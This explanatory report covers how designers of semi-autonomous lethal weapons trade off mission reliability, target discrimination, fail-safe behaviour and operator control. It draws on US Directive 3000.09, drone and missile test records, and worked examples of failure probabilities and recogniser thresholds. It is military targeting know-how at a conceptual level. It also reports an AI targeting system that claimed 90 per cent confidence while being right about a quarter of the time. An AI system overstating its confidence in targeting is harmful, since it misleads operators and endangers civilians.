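# Autonomy in lethal weapons: how designers balance reliability, target discrimination, fail-safe behaviour and operator control

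## What a semi-autonomous weapon is and what its designers must balance

A semi-autonomous weapon finds, tracks or homes in on targets automatically, but a person chooses what it attacks. Some homing missiles have worked this way for decades. Many loitering munitions also work this way. These are small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circle over an area until an operator picks a target, then dive onto it. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack a target without further action by an operator.

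Designers of semi-autonomous weapons work towards four goals. The weapon has to work in combat, despite dust, weather and enemy action. It has to distinguish targets from everything else. If it malfunctions, it should endanger as few people as possible. An operator has to be able to direct it and, within limits, stop it. These goals conflict. Software that accepts fewer doubtful objects as targets spares more civilians but misses more of the enemy. A weapon that aborts its attack whenever its radio signal fades protects bystanders, but it also lets the enemy stop it simply by jamming the signal.

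### One engagement, step by step

Strictly speaking, an engagement runs from the decision to attack one target to the effect on it, but the machine's work begins earlier. For example, a unit might send a loitering munition with a camera to look for enemy armoured vehicles.

Detection software first scans the camera's images and marks patches that stand out from the ground as possible vehicles. Tracking software links these marks from one image to the next, so that a moving truck keeps a single label. Identification software, called the recogniser, then sorts each tracked object into a class and scores its resemblance to the vehicles in its training images. If the score is above a set threshold, the object appears on the operator's screen as a potential target.

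The operator then decides whether to select the vehicle as a target. She considers the camera picture along with what it cannot show, such as where friendly troops are, what the commander has ordered and who else uses the road. If she selects the vehicle, the next step is firing, which for a loitering munition means committing it to the dive. Software may choose the exact moment. In the last part of the flight, the weapon steers itself onto the chosen vehicle, which engineers call terminal guidance. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, a person flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, until the final dive, and the guidance could pursue the selected target even after the data link was lost. The last step is assessment, in which an operator or an image-analysis program judges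 from new pictures whether the attack worked and whether the target needs a second one.

Of these seven steps, only selection has to stay with a person. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) lists tasks that a machine may perform in a semi-autonomous weapon, provided the operator decides which targets to engage: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in. The list does not include assessment, but it is open-ended.

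That human step is important, but it is less independent than it looks, because the operator chooses from what the software shows her. She cannot select a tank that the detector missed, and if the software labels a school bus "armoured vehicle", it appears on her screen as a recommended target.

### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised, autonomous

Directive 3000.09 defines three kinds of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon, so it can attack without an operator's approval, but its operator can intervene and stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs.

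Journalists and academics more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, the loop being the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, which leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. The match is loose because the phrases suggest that a person watches throughout, and the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not require this. It includes "fire and forget" missiles, whose seeker may switch on and find the target only after launch, when no one can call the missile back. The Department of Defense counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew selects the targets before launch and uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that only those targets are in the seeker's field of search when it switches on.

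The word "intended" also matters, because it ties the category to how the armed forces plan to use a weapon, even though the hardware may be capable of more. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each engagement. Just Security concludes that the Altius is potentially autonomous but reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon. Outsiders can hardly check such a claim. After a 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya, some analysts took the Turkish Kargu-2 drone for a fully autonomous weapon, because it had apparently attacked retreating forces without a data connection to its operator. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions.

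Under the American directive, how much senior review a weapon gets depends on how it is classified. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Its general standard is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. American diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level changes with the setting.

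Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American definition the "standard view" and find similar ones at the International Committee of the Red Cross, at Human Rights Watch and, for lethal systems, in a text agreed by a United Nations expert group. They object that it is very broad. Read literally, it covers missiles that home on radar signals, missile-defence systems and even landmines, all of which have existed for decades. (Directive 3000.09 excludes mines from its scope.) The British Ministry of Defence until recently used a much narrower definition, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood's main complaint about this definition is that Britain could use it to declare that it had no autonomous weapons and planned none. The broad definition is more useful for questions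 of design because it depends on who or what picks the target, which can be observed.

### The tank formation that scatters

An operator can select a "specific target group" instead of selecting each target individually. The Department of Defense defines this as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class or type of target does not qualify, so a weapon set to attack any tank of a certain model is selecting its own targets.

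Just Security applies the definition to a hard case. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover. May the drones search the area for them one by one?

The weapon is arguably still semi-autonomous after the tanks move, because the operator selected these same tanks, and it would be odd if an enemy could change a weapon's legal class by driving behind some trees. But the recogniser responds only to appearance, so it cannot distinguish a tank in the original column from any other tank of that model. The tanks were a discrete group because they were in a known place at a known time, and that information is soon out of date. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after twenty minutes, so at launch the tanks may already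 be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which grows while the drones are in the air. A drone that searches this circle for anything resembling a tank is in effect attacking a type of target rather than the group the operator selected.

The directive does not settle the case, but its clause on fire-and-forget missiles suggests a sensible test, which is how likely the seeker is to meet only the selected targets. The operator's choice arguably still holds in empty desert, where the scattered tanks are the only ones the seeker could find, but not near a front line, where it may also meet a second enemy unit, friendly tanks or a surrendering crew. On this reading, the same drone with the same software can be semi-autonomous at launch and autonomous on arrival. Designers can make this shift less likely by limiting search time and area, and the directive requires a weapon that cannot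 finish within the operator's intended limits to break off or ask for new input. However, every such limit also lets some of the original tanks escape. Just Security points out that it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would be held accountable for an unlawful strike at the end of the search.

### Where the directive stands

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text took effect on 25 January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed on 5 June 2026, orders an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk,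 and asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or curtailed human judgement.

A search of news coverage up to 2 December 2026 found no successor to the 2023 directive. Lundgren and Wood, in a draft of 3 November, still quote its definition as the American one. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new military command for drones and robotic systems, with first operations due by October 2027, and mentions no new directive. The 2023 text could still have been replaced without public notice. The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without telling the public, and the change became known only in June through a Bloomberg report, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That doctrine describes present practice as "human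 in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Until a new directive appears, the 2023 definitions are the best available, and most of the engineering questions would remain even if the wording changed.

### Four requirements and two errors

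The four goals need more exact names.

- Mission reliability is the probability that the weapon completes its task under stated conditions.
- Target discrimination is the ability to tell a valid target from civilians, friendly forces, decoys and background.
- Fail-safe behaviour means that a weapon with a fault goes into a safe state, a condition in which it no longer endangers people.
- Operator control is the ability of a person to choose the target, follow what the weapon is doing and change or stop it in time.

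A weapon and its operator, or the weapon alone, can make two basic errors in discrimination: missing a valid target or striking a wrong one. A missed tank may go on to kill the soldiers the weapon was meant to protect, and a wrong strike may kill a family in a car. Striking a wrong target is one form of what the Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, which covers any attack on people or things that the weapon's commander or operator had not meant to target. The term also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a weapon can hit the tank the operator chose and still produce an unintended engagement if the blast kills too many people nearby.

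Designers could eliminate mistaken attacks with a weapon that never attacks, or missed targets with one that attacks everything. Directive 3000.09 addresses the first case in its glossary, under "failure", which it defines broadly as any loss of intended function, with causes ranging from coding errors and human mistakes to jamming and decoys. In the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

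A car maker can treat a stationary car as the safe fallback for most faults, but a weapon that stays inert has failed at its job. The directive leaves the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the department's research and engineering branch rather than putting a number on "acceptable". The right number would in any case depend on the consequences of a miss and of a wrong strike in a given battle.

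An invented case illustrates the trade-off. An area holds 4 enemy armoured vehicles and 96 civilian vehicles. The recogniser accepts each vehicle as a target or rejects it. There are enough weapons to strike every vehicle it accepts, so a shortage of weapons cannot hide its mistakes. The detection rate is the share of the 4 real targets that it accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 96 civilian vehicles that it accepts. Raising the acceptance threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, and lowering it does the reverse. The case leaves out decoys, friendly forces and, for now, the operator, who checks the recogniser's output.

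## Mission reliability and the cost of a failed weapon

The invented case assumed enough weapons for every vehicle the recogniser accepted, and that every weapon worked. Real weapons jam on the launcher, crash on the way, fail to find the target, miss it, or hit it without exploding. Mission reliability is the probability of completing the whole task, so it accounts for all of these failures.

A reliable weapon is not necessarily a safe one. A missile that never leaves its launcher has failed at its task but may endanger nobody, while a missile that works every time will kill the passengers of a school bus if its operator has taken the bus for a troop carrier. (A dud that comes down armed is dangerous too, to whoever finds it.)

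Accuracy is narrower than reliability because it measures how close a weapon lands to its aim point and excludes weapons that fail before then. People easily confuse the two. The HX-2, a German attack drone, reached its target in only 5 of 14 Ukrainian missions. *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*, an article on the news site Militarnyi, lists unstable video and trouble acquiring targets among the causes. These faults are weak evidence of how precisely the drone flies onto a target it has acquired.

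Predictability is different from reliability. A drone whose battery always fails in severe frost is unreliable in winter, but commanders can foresee the failure and plan around it. A drone that fails one time in ten for no known reason is more reliable over the winter but less predictable.

### The same weapon in different hands

Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that it often makes no sense to ask whether a weapon is reliable without specifying the task and the user. He concludes that critics of autonomous weapons should compare soldiers using them with soldiers using conventional weapons, rather than compare a machine with a human.

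A missile's reliability can depend on the aircraft that carries it. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, judged the AIM-9X Block II, an American air-to-air missile, suitable for service on the F-15 and F-16 fighters but not on the F/A-18. The missile was the same on all three aircraft, but software on the F/A-18 caused too many failures in the missile's built-in self-tests.

Molinelli (2025), in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, reports that the HX-2 flew 15 times during a British Army exercise in 2025. Staff from Helsing, the Munich company that makes it, carried out only the first launch, and soldiers of the Royal Regiment of Scotland carried out the rest. That makes the trial more informative about reliability than a demonstration by the maker's own engineers, though it did not test the weapon under enemy fire.

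### Five steps, multiplied

A mission is a chain of steps, and the weapon has to get through all of them. Suppose that a loitering munition launches properly 95 times in 100. Of those that launch, 90 per cent arrive in the target area. Of those that arrive, 90 per cent acquire the target, 85 per cent of these hit it, and 95 per cent of the warheads that hit detonate. These are illustrative figures, not measurements of a real weapon. The mission reliability is their product:

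0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62

The weapon fails on 38 missions out of 100, even though none of the five steps fails more than 15 times in 100. To reach 90 per cent reliability overall, each step would have to work about 98 times in 100.

One unreliable step makes the whole mission unreliable, however well the others work. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Militarnyi, only 25 per cent of the HX-2s in one series of front-line tests could launch, and three sources blamed mechanical trouble with the catapult. If the invented munition had that launch rate and kept its other figures, its mission reliability would drop from 62 to 16 per cent. For the same reason, engineers gain most by improving the weakest step. Raising the munition's hit rate from 0.85 to 0.95 would bring its mission reliability from 62 to 69 per cent, while raising its launch rate from 0.95 to 0.99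 would bring it only to 65 per cent.

The chain also shows how the other three requirements can reduce mission reliability. If designers raise the recogniser's threshold to protect civilian vehicles, and the drone then acquires 70 per cent of its targets instead of 90, mission reliability falls to 48 per cent. A rule that makes the drone turn back whenever its radio signal fades also reduces mission reliability, because fewer drones reach the target area.

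### Sending several

A commander who needs better odds than 62 per cent can wait for a better weapon or send more of the ones at hand. If failures are independent, meaning that one drone's failure doesn't change the odds of another's, the probability that all of them fail shrinks quickly as more are sent. Each drone fails with probability 0.38, so three all fail with probability 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38, or about 5 per cent. The chance of at least one success is therefore 94.5 per cent with three drones, and it rises to 97.9 per cent with four. Cheap, expendable weapons are attractive for this reason, since four of these drones are more likely to succeed than one missile with a reliability of 95 per cent, and they may well cost less.

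Independence is a strong assumption, though, because drones from one production line have the same parts and software. An article on the Hungarian site Corvinák points out that human operators differ from one another even after identical training, whereas mass-produced weapons are virtually identical, so an error can affect the whole stock. It concludes that armies should assess the combined risk from all the copies rather than the risk from one. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when one cause, such as a shared software fault, makes many weapons fail in the same way.

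Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared fault disables every drone of the type on a given day, and that a single drone still succeeds 62 per cent of the time overall. On the 90 per cent of days without the fault, each drone must succeed with probability 0.62 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.69, so four drones all fail only about 1 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds on any given day is therefore 0.90 × (1 − 0.31⁴), or about 89 per cent.

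| Drones sent | Success if failures are independent | Success with a 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 81.4% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 89.7% |

The right-hand column never exceeds 90 per cent, even with a thousand drones. Testing the drones one at a time, each on a different day, would not distinguish the two cases, because both would give 62 per cent.

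Uncrewed vehicles that run the same software can share its faults. In May 2025 more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Lattice, Anduril's control software, stopped together after they failed to follow their instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Stopping was arguably the safe reaction, but in combat it would have put the whole group out of action at once. A year later an uncrewed American fighter, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the loss to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight. The company halted flight tests and changed the software before flying again. It had little choice, because the error could have recurred in any aircraft with the same autopilot.

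A single problem outside the weapons can make many of them fail at once. A jammer can cut off a whole flight of drones, a faulty catapult can keep them all on the ground, and a wrong grid reference can send them all to an empty field.

Using more than one type of drone can reduce the risk from shared faults. If a commander sends two drones each of two types, and each type has its own separate 10 per cent risk of a shared fault, the chance of at least one success is about 96.5 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for four drones of one type. Bloomberg reported that Germany has split its order for loitering munitions between Helsing and a second start-up, Stark, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. The benefit disappears if both types rely on the same component or satellite navigation signal.

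### On the range and at the front

Published results for the HX-2 drone range from perfect to poor. In a secret comparative trial at Munster, in northern Germany, in October 2025, it scored 17 hits in 17 launches, according to press reports relayed by United24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet. At a US Army exercise in Lithuania, it scored 15 hits and two near misses in 17 sorties while tracking targets under jamming, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*.

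The 5 successes in 14 missions come from Ukraine. Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), citing internal information from the German defence ministry, attributes most of the failures to technical problems (unstable video, limits in target acquisition and rigid sensor systems) rather than Russian countermeasures. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming for the same 36 per cent success rate. The two accounts may partly describe the same failures, because jamming can make a video link unstable.

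Helsing replied that Ukrainian troops had so far used only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s at the front, too few for any reliable conclusion, and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual. It puts the drone's hit rate in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya at or near 100 per cent. The company is right that 14 missions are few. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for 5 successes in 14 missions is about 13 to 65 per cent. But the interval for 17 hits in 17 is about 80 to 100 per cent, and the two do not overlap. A difference in the conditions or the drones therefore explains the gap better than chance alone.

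A German military presentation, seen by Bloomberg and summarised in UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*, lists three planned AI functions for Helsing's HX-2 drone: terminal guidance, navigation on the way to the target, and visual target acquisition. The drones in the Ukrainian tests did not have all three installed. Helsing said that it did not know of the presentation and that the unit behind the tests had since asked for more than 1,000 further drones. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* reports that soldiers of a Ukrainian brigade spoke of hits from about 80 per cent of launches, but without the number of launches this is weak evidence.

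Stark's Virtus drone improved abruptly. In autumn 2025 it missed on all four attempts, two in Kenya and two in Germany. The Jerusalem Post reports that witnesses to the German trial told the Financial Times that one drone veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into woodland. Stark replied that it works by "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration", according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. By December, Germany's top general, Carsten Breuer, was citing hit probabilities above 90 per cent for both the Virtus and the HX-2 in tests at an army training centre, DroneXL (2026) reports.

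Two months may be enough to repair a battery or a guidance fault, or to arrange an easier test. Video from the December series shows a truck-sized target on a training range. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, describes the live-fire trials that both drones passed in November 2026 as a step towards first deliveries before the end of the year. According to UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*, the German procurement office did not disclose the number of launches or the success rate.

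The German armed forces seem not to expect 90 per cent in a war. They apparently plan for an effective hit rate of at least 25 per cent in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). That figure is an assumption, not a measurement, but it is closer to the Ukrainian result than to any from a test range. At 25 per cent, a unit needs eleven drones, rather than three or four, for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, assuming that failures are independent.

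### Crashes without a denominator

Many failures reach the public as anecdotes. In November 2025 one of Anduril's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet to the ground during a US Air Force test in Florida, and a second spiralled down in another test soon afterwards. The company called such incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* could not establish how many test flights had failed. Two crashes would be disastrous in four flights but unremarkable in four hundred, so the episode does not show how often the Altius fails. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that the bad press is "what happens when you disrupt an industry". That may be so, but the company would answer its critics better by publishing a failure rate.

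The record of uncrewed boats has the same gap. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and fell back into the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated while being towed and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, which said it stood behind the safety of its product.

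Reports of successful drone boat tests also don't show how often the boats fail. In 2026 a T38 Devil Ray, a small US Navy drone boat, ran for 192 hours off California with no crew and no escort, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). HII, an American shipbuilder, announced that two of its Romulus boats had passed government sea tests, but MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* gives no count of failures. One successful eight-day voyage proves that the boat can run that long, but a navy planning an operation with fifty boats would want to know how many will still be running on the eighth day.

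### An expensive missile for comparison

Expensive guided missiles also fail. In flight tests of the AIM-9X Block II, 15 of 19 scored launches (79 per cent) achieved a lethal intercept. The HX-2 succeeded in 15 of 17 attempts in Lithuania, but these results do not show which weapon is more reliable, because the AIM-9X has to intercept an aircraft in flight and the HX-2 attacks targets on the ground.

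The American missile stands out more for the evidence behind it. Besides the launches, the test programme included 20,000 simulation runs and 2,402 hours of flight under an aircraft's wing to see whether vibration and cold would break the missile. It also had to meet a public requirement of a mean time of 500 hours between critical failures. DOT&E reported that at one stage the missile had suffered 22 failures in 6,353 hours, an average of one every 289 hours, and was well behind schedule for meeting the requirement. If failures come at a constant rate, a missile with that average has about a 1 per cent chance of breaking down during a three-hour flight, compared with 0.6 per cent for one that meets the requirement. Such a requirement covers only the missile's condition before launch. According to DOT&E, by 2021 the missile, with newer software, was meeting or exceeding its requirements for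 acquiring and killing targets, though the detailed figures are classified.

The JASSM, an American cruise missile that weighs about a tonne, took longer to become reliable. In a year of tests reported in 2004, seven of 15 launches succeeded, six failed and two did not count, according to Trimble. The Air Force still moved it into full-rate production. It later set a standard of 90 per cent and threatened to cancel further purchases, when the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was claiming "significantly over 80 percent", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In a later series of 16 flights, 15 succeeded and one missile failed to detonate, according to the magazine's *JASSM Success*. The early JASSM was no more dependable than many of today's cheap drones, and improving it took years of repairs and tests.

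### What more reliability costs

Engineers can often make a weapon more reliable through redundancy, which means fitting two of a part so that either one is enough. Two independent launch mechanisms that each work 95 per cent of the time give a launch rate of 99.75 per cent, but they raise the invented munition's mission reliability only from 62 to 65 per cent. A second launch mechanism on the ground costs money and takes up space in a truck, while a second battery or camera on the munition also adds weight. The whole HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms, so every spare part leaves less weight for the flight battery or the warhead. Adding a second computer that runs the same program doesn't protect against faults in that program.

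More testing takes time and money, and it becomes more expensive as the price of each weapon rises. In 2024 the test plan for a software update to the AIM-9X did not include enough live missiles to check two new capabilities properly, and the programme office blamed limited resources, according to DOT&E's *AIM-9X Block II Sidewinder*. Cheap drones are easier to expend in tests. Germany's planned contract with Helsing came to €267.7 million for 4,350 drones, simulators and training equipment, or roughly €61,500 per drone with the other equipment included. At that price, a trial with 17 launches uses about €1 million worth of drones. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* reports Stark's view that early failures are part of the method. That view is defensible for a drone at this price, as long as the failures happen on a test range and the company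 counts them.

Germany is developing, testing and introducing the drones at the same time, to get them to the troops sooner. Parliament's budget committee approved a first contract of about €268 million for each company in February 2026, and further orders depend on technical progress and new approval. Ordering in stages limits the loss if the drones perform poorly, but the first brigade may have to train on weapons whose reliability in combat is unknown.

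If weapons fail independently, a buyer who cares only about the average cost of a success can compare them by dividing price by reliability. At €61,500 a drone, a success costs about €246,000 if a quarter of the drones work and about €68,000 if 90 per cent do. A weapon with 90 per cent reliability is therefore worth up to 3.6 times the price of one with 25 per cent. A buyer who instead wants a 95 per cent chance of destroying one particular target needs eleven of the less reliable weapons or two of the more reliable ones, so the more reliable weapon is worth up to 5.5 times the price.

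For boats, the price ratio is less favourable to the expensive weapon. Ukrainian drone boats, which operators mostly steer by remote control, cost close to $250,000, while American boats built to move in swarms without human command can cost a few million dollars. A $3 million boat would have to succeed twelve times as often as a $250,000 one to achieve the same number of successes per dollar, which is impossible if the cheaper boat works even one time in ten. The expensive boat is then worth its price only if it can return for another mission or do work that the cheaper one cannot.

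Using more weapons is sometimes a poor substitute for making each one reliable. The first failed attack may warn the target, which then drives away. A ship or aircraft may have room for only a few weapons, and a bunker may need a larger warhead than any small drone can carry. The purchase price also leaves out the harm a failure can do to others. A tank that survives the attack may fire on soldiers, and a crashed drone's burning battery may endanger people who live near the woods where it lands.

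Sending several drones to secure one hit can leave working drones without a target. Of four drones with a reliability of 62 per cent, about 2.5 work on average, though one is enough. If time allows, the unit can send them one at a time and stop at the first confirmed hit, which takes about 1.6 drones on average. If it has to send all four together, one or two working drones will often arrive at a target that is already burning. They can dive on the wreck, crash somewhere harmless or look for another target, which the operator then has to select quickly from whatever the recogniser has detected.

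## Telling targets from everything else

An operator who redirects a leftover drone has to decide whether another vehicle is a valid target. That decision combines four judgements, and software is much better at some than at others.

Detection means finding that an object is there. Classification means sorting it into a type, such as tank or lorry. Identification means establishing which tank it is, or at least whose it is. A fourth judgement is whether the law allows an attack on this tank at this moment.

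The recogniser mostly classifies. It can help with identification if the two sides use different equipment, but in Ukraine both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks. The legal judgement depends on more than the object. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists three duties that international humanitarian law attaches to every attack: attackers must tell military objectives from civilians, respect proportionality and first take all feasible precautions. Proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even when the recogniser is right about an enemy tank, the attack can still be unlawful because a full bus has stopped next to it.

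An attack can also kill the wrong people after a correct detection. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, a Pentagon targeting programme, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor says they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in deciding who was in it.

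### Scores and thresholds

Developers train a recogniser on labelled images of tanks, lorries, cars and empty fields to pick out patterns of shape, brightness or heat that tend to go with each label. The recogniser then scores how well a new object fits those patterns. In the systems that *Receiver operating characteristic and confidence error metrics* (2005) analyses, the score is the predicted probability that the object is a target.

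Real targets tend to score high and other objects low, but their scores overlap. A tank half hidden by a hedge might score 0.6, and so might a lorry with a long steel pipe on its roof. The system would classify both as targets at a threshold of 0.5 and neither at 0.7.

Engineers plot this choice on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. Each threshold gives one point, and varying the threshold traces the curve (Kerekes, 2008). The strictest threshold rejects everything and sits in the bottom left corner, while the loosest accepts everything and sits in the top right. Random guessing would produce a straight diagonal between these corners. A useful recogniser's curve bulges towards the top left corner, which represents accepting every target and nothing else.

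Changing the threshold only moves a recogniser along its curve. If a supplier says an update raised the detection rate from 70 to 90 per cent, the buyer should ask what happened to the false-alarm rate, because the supplier may have just lowered the threshold. Improving the curve requires a better sensor, better training data or more time to look at each object.

The buyer should also ask what the testers counted when they calculated the false-alarm rate. Kerekes, writing about remote sensing, divides false detections by the number of background pixels. By that measure, a rate of 0.2 per cent would mean about 2,000 false detections in a one-megapixel image. The rates in the invented case are based on whole vehicles.

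### Four tanks among a hundred vehicles

That case had 4 enemy armoured vehicles and 96 civilian ones. Suppose the recogniser's detection rate is 90 per cent and its false-alarm rate 2 per cent. On average it accepts 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 real targets and 96 × 0.02 = 1.92 civilian vehicles. If the weapons strike everything it accepts, the share of correct strikes is

3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 1.92) ≈ 65%

About one strike in three hits a civilian vehicle, even though the recogniser wrongly accepts only one civilian vehicle in fifty.

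A stricter threshold might lower the detection rate to 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent. The recogniser would then accept 2.8 real targets and 0.19 civilian vehicles on average, so 94 per cent of strikes would be against real targets. For each additional tank that escaped, about two fewer civilian vehicles would be hit.

The looser setting does so badly because of the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the vehicles. Here it is 4 per cent. Civilian vehicles outnumber tanks by 24 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many mistakes. Statisticians call the share of correct acceptances the positive predictive value, and NCSS's *One ROC Curve and Cutoff Analysis*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, includes a version that adjusts for a known base rate. The same recogniser gives very different results in different places:

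| Real targets among the vehicles | Correct strikes at 90% detection and 2% false alarms | Correct strikes at 70% detection and 0.2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| 4 in 100 | 65.2% | 93.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 25.9% |

On a busy road with one tank among a thousand vehicles, three out of four strikes are wrong even at the stricter setting. A manufacturer therefore can't promise what share of strikes will be correct. It can measure only the two rates, and the armed forces have to estimate the base rate wherever they plan to use the weapon. Almost any recogniser will look good on a test range where half the vehicles are tanks.

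### The cost of each error

Which threshold is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that a particular vehicle is a valid target, Cw the cost of a wrong strike and Cm the cost of a missed target. A strike is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Holding fire costs something only if the vehicle was a target after all, so its expected cost is p × Cm. Striking is the less costly choice if

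(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm

which rearranges to

p > Cw ÷ (Cw + Cm)

If a wrong strike and a missed target are equally bad, the weapon should engage only when the probability that the object is a target is above 50 per cent. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the required probability is 90 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99 per cent.

The rule applies to each vehicle separately, so a high average does not justify every strike. At the looser setting, 65 per cent of accepted vehicles are targets, which is above the 50 per cent threshold for a commander who considers the two errors equally bad. But the extra vehicles it accepts, compared with the stricter setting, are on average 0.8 real targets and 1.73 civilian vehicles. Only 32 per cent of these are targets, which is below the commander's threshold. The stricter setting is better for anyone who considers a wrong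 strike at least half as bad as a missed tank.

The rule also needs a true probability, and a recogniser's confidence score may not be one. *Receiver operating characteristic and confidence error metrics* examines confidence as well as the ROC curve because a recogniser can correctly rank tanks above lorries and still report far too much confidence. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes an experimental US Air Force system that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. An Air Force general attributed this to the wrong training data. If the 25 per cent refers to the objects that the system declared to be targets, a commander who required 90 per cent confidence would have made about three wrong strikes for every correct one. That ratio would be acceptable only to someone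 who considered a missed target at least three times as bad as a wrong strike.

Looking again is often a third choice. Another pass over the vehicle may use a minute of battery life and show whether it is a target, and the legal duty to take feasible precautions also favours a second look.

### Doubt and the law

A lawyer could object that the law of distinction does not involve trade-offs, because it forbids attacking civilians however much an army might gain by it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also covers cases of doubt. Attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one (Article 50). If they are unsure whether a school, a house or a place of worship is in military use, they must presume that it is not (Article 52).

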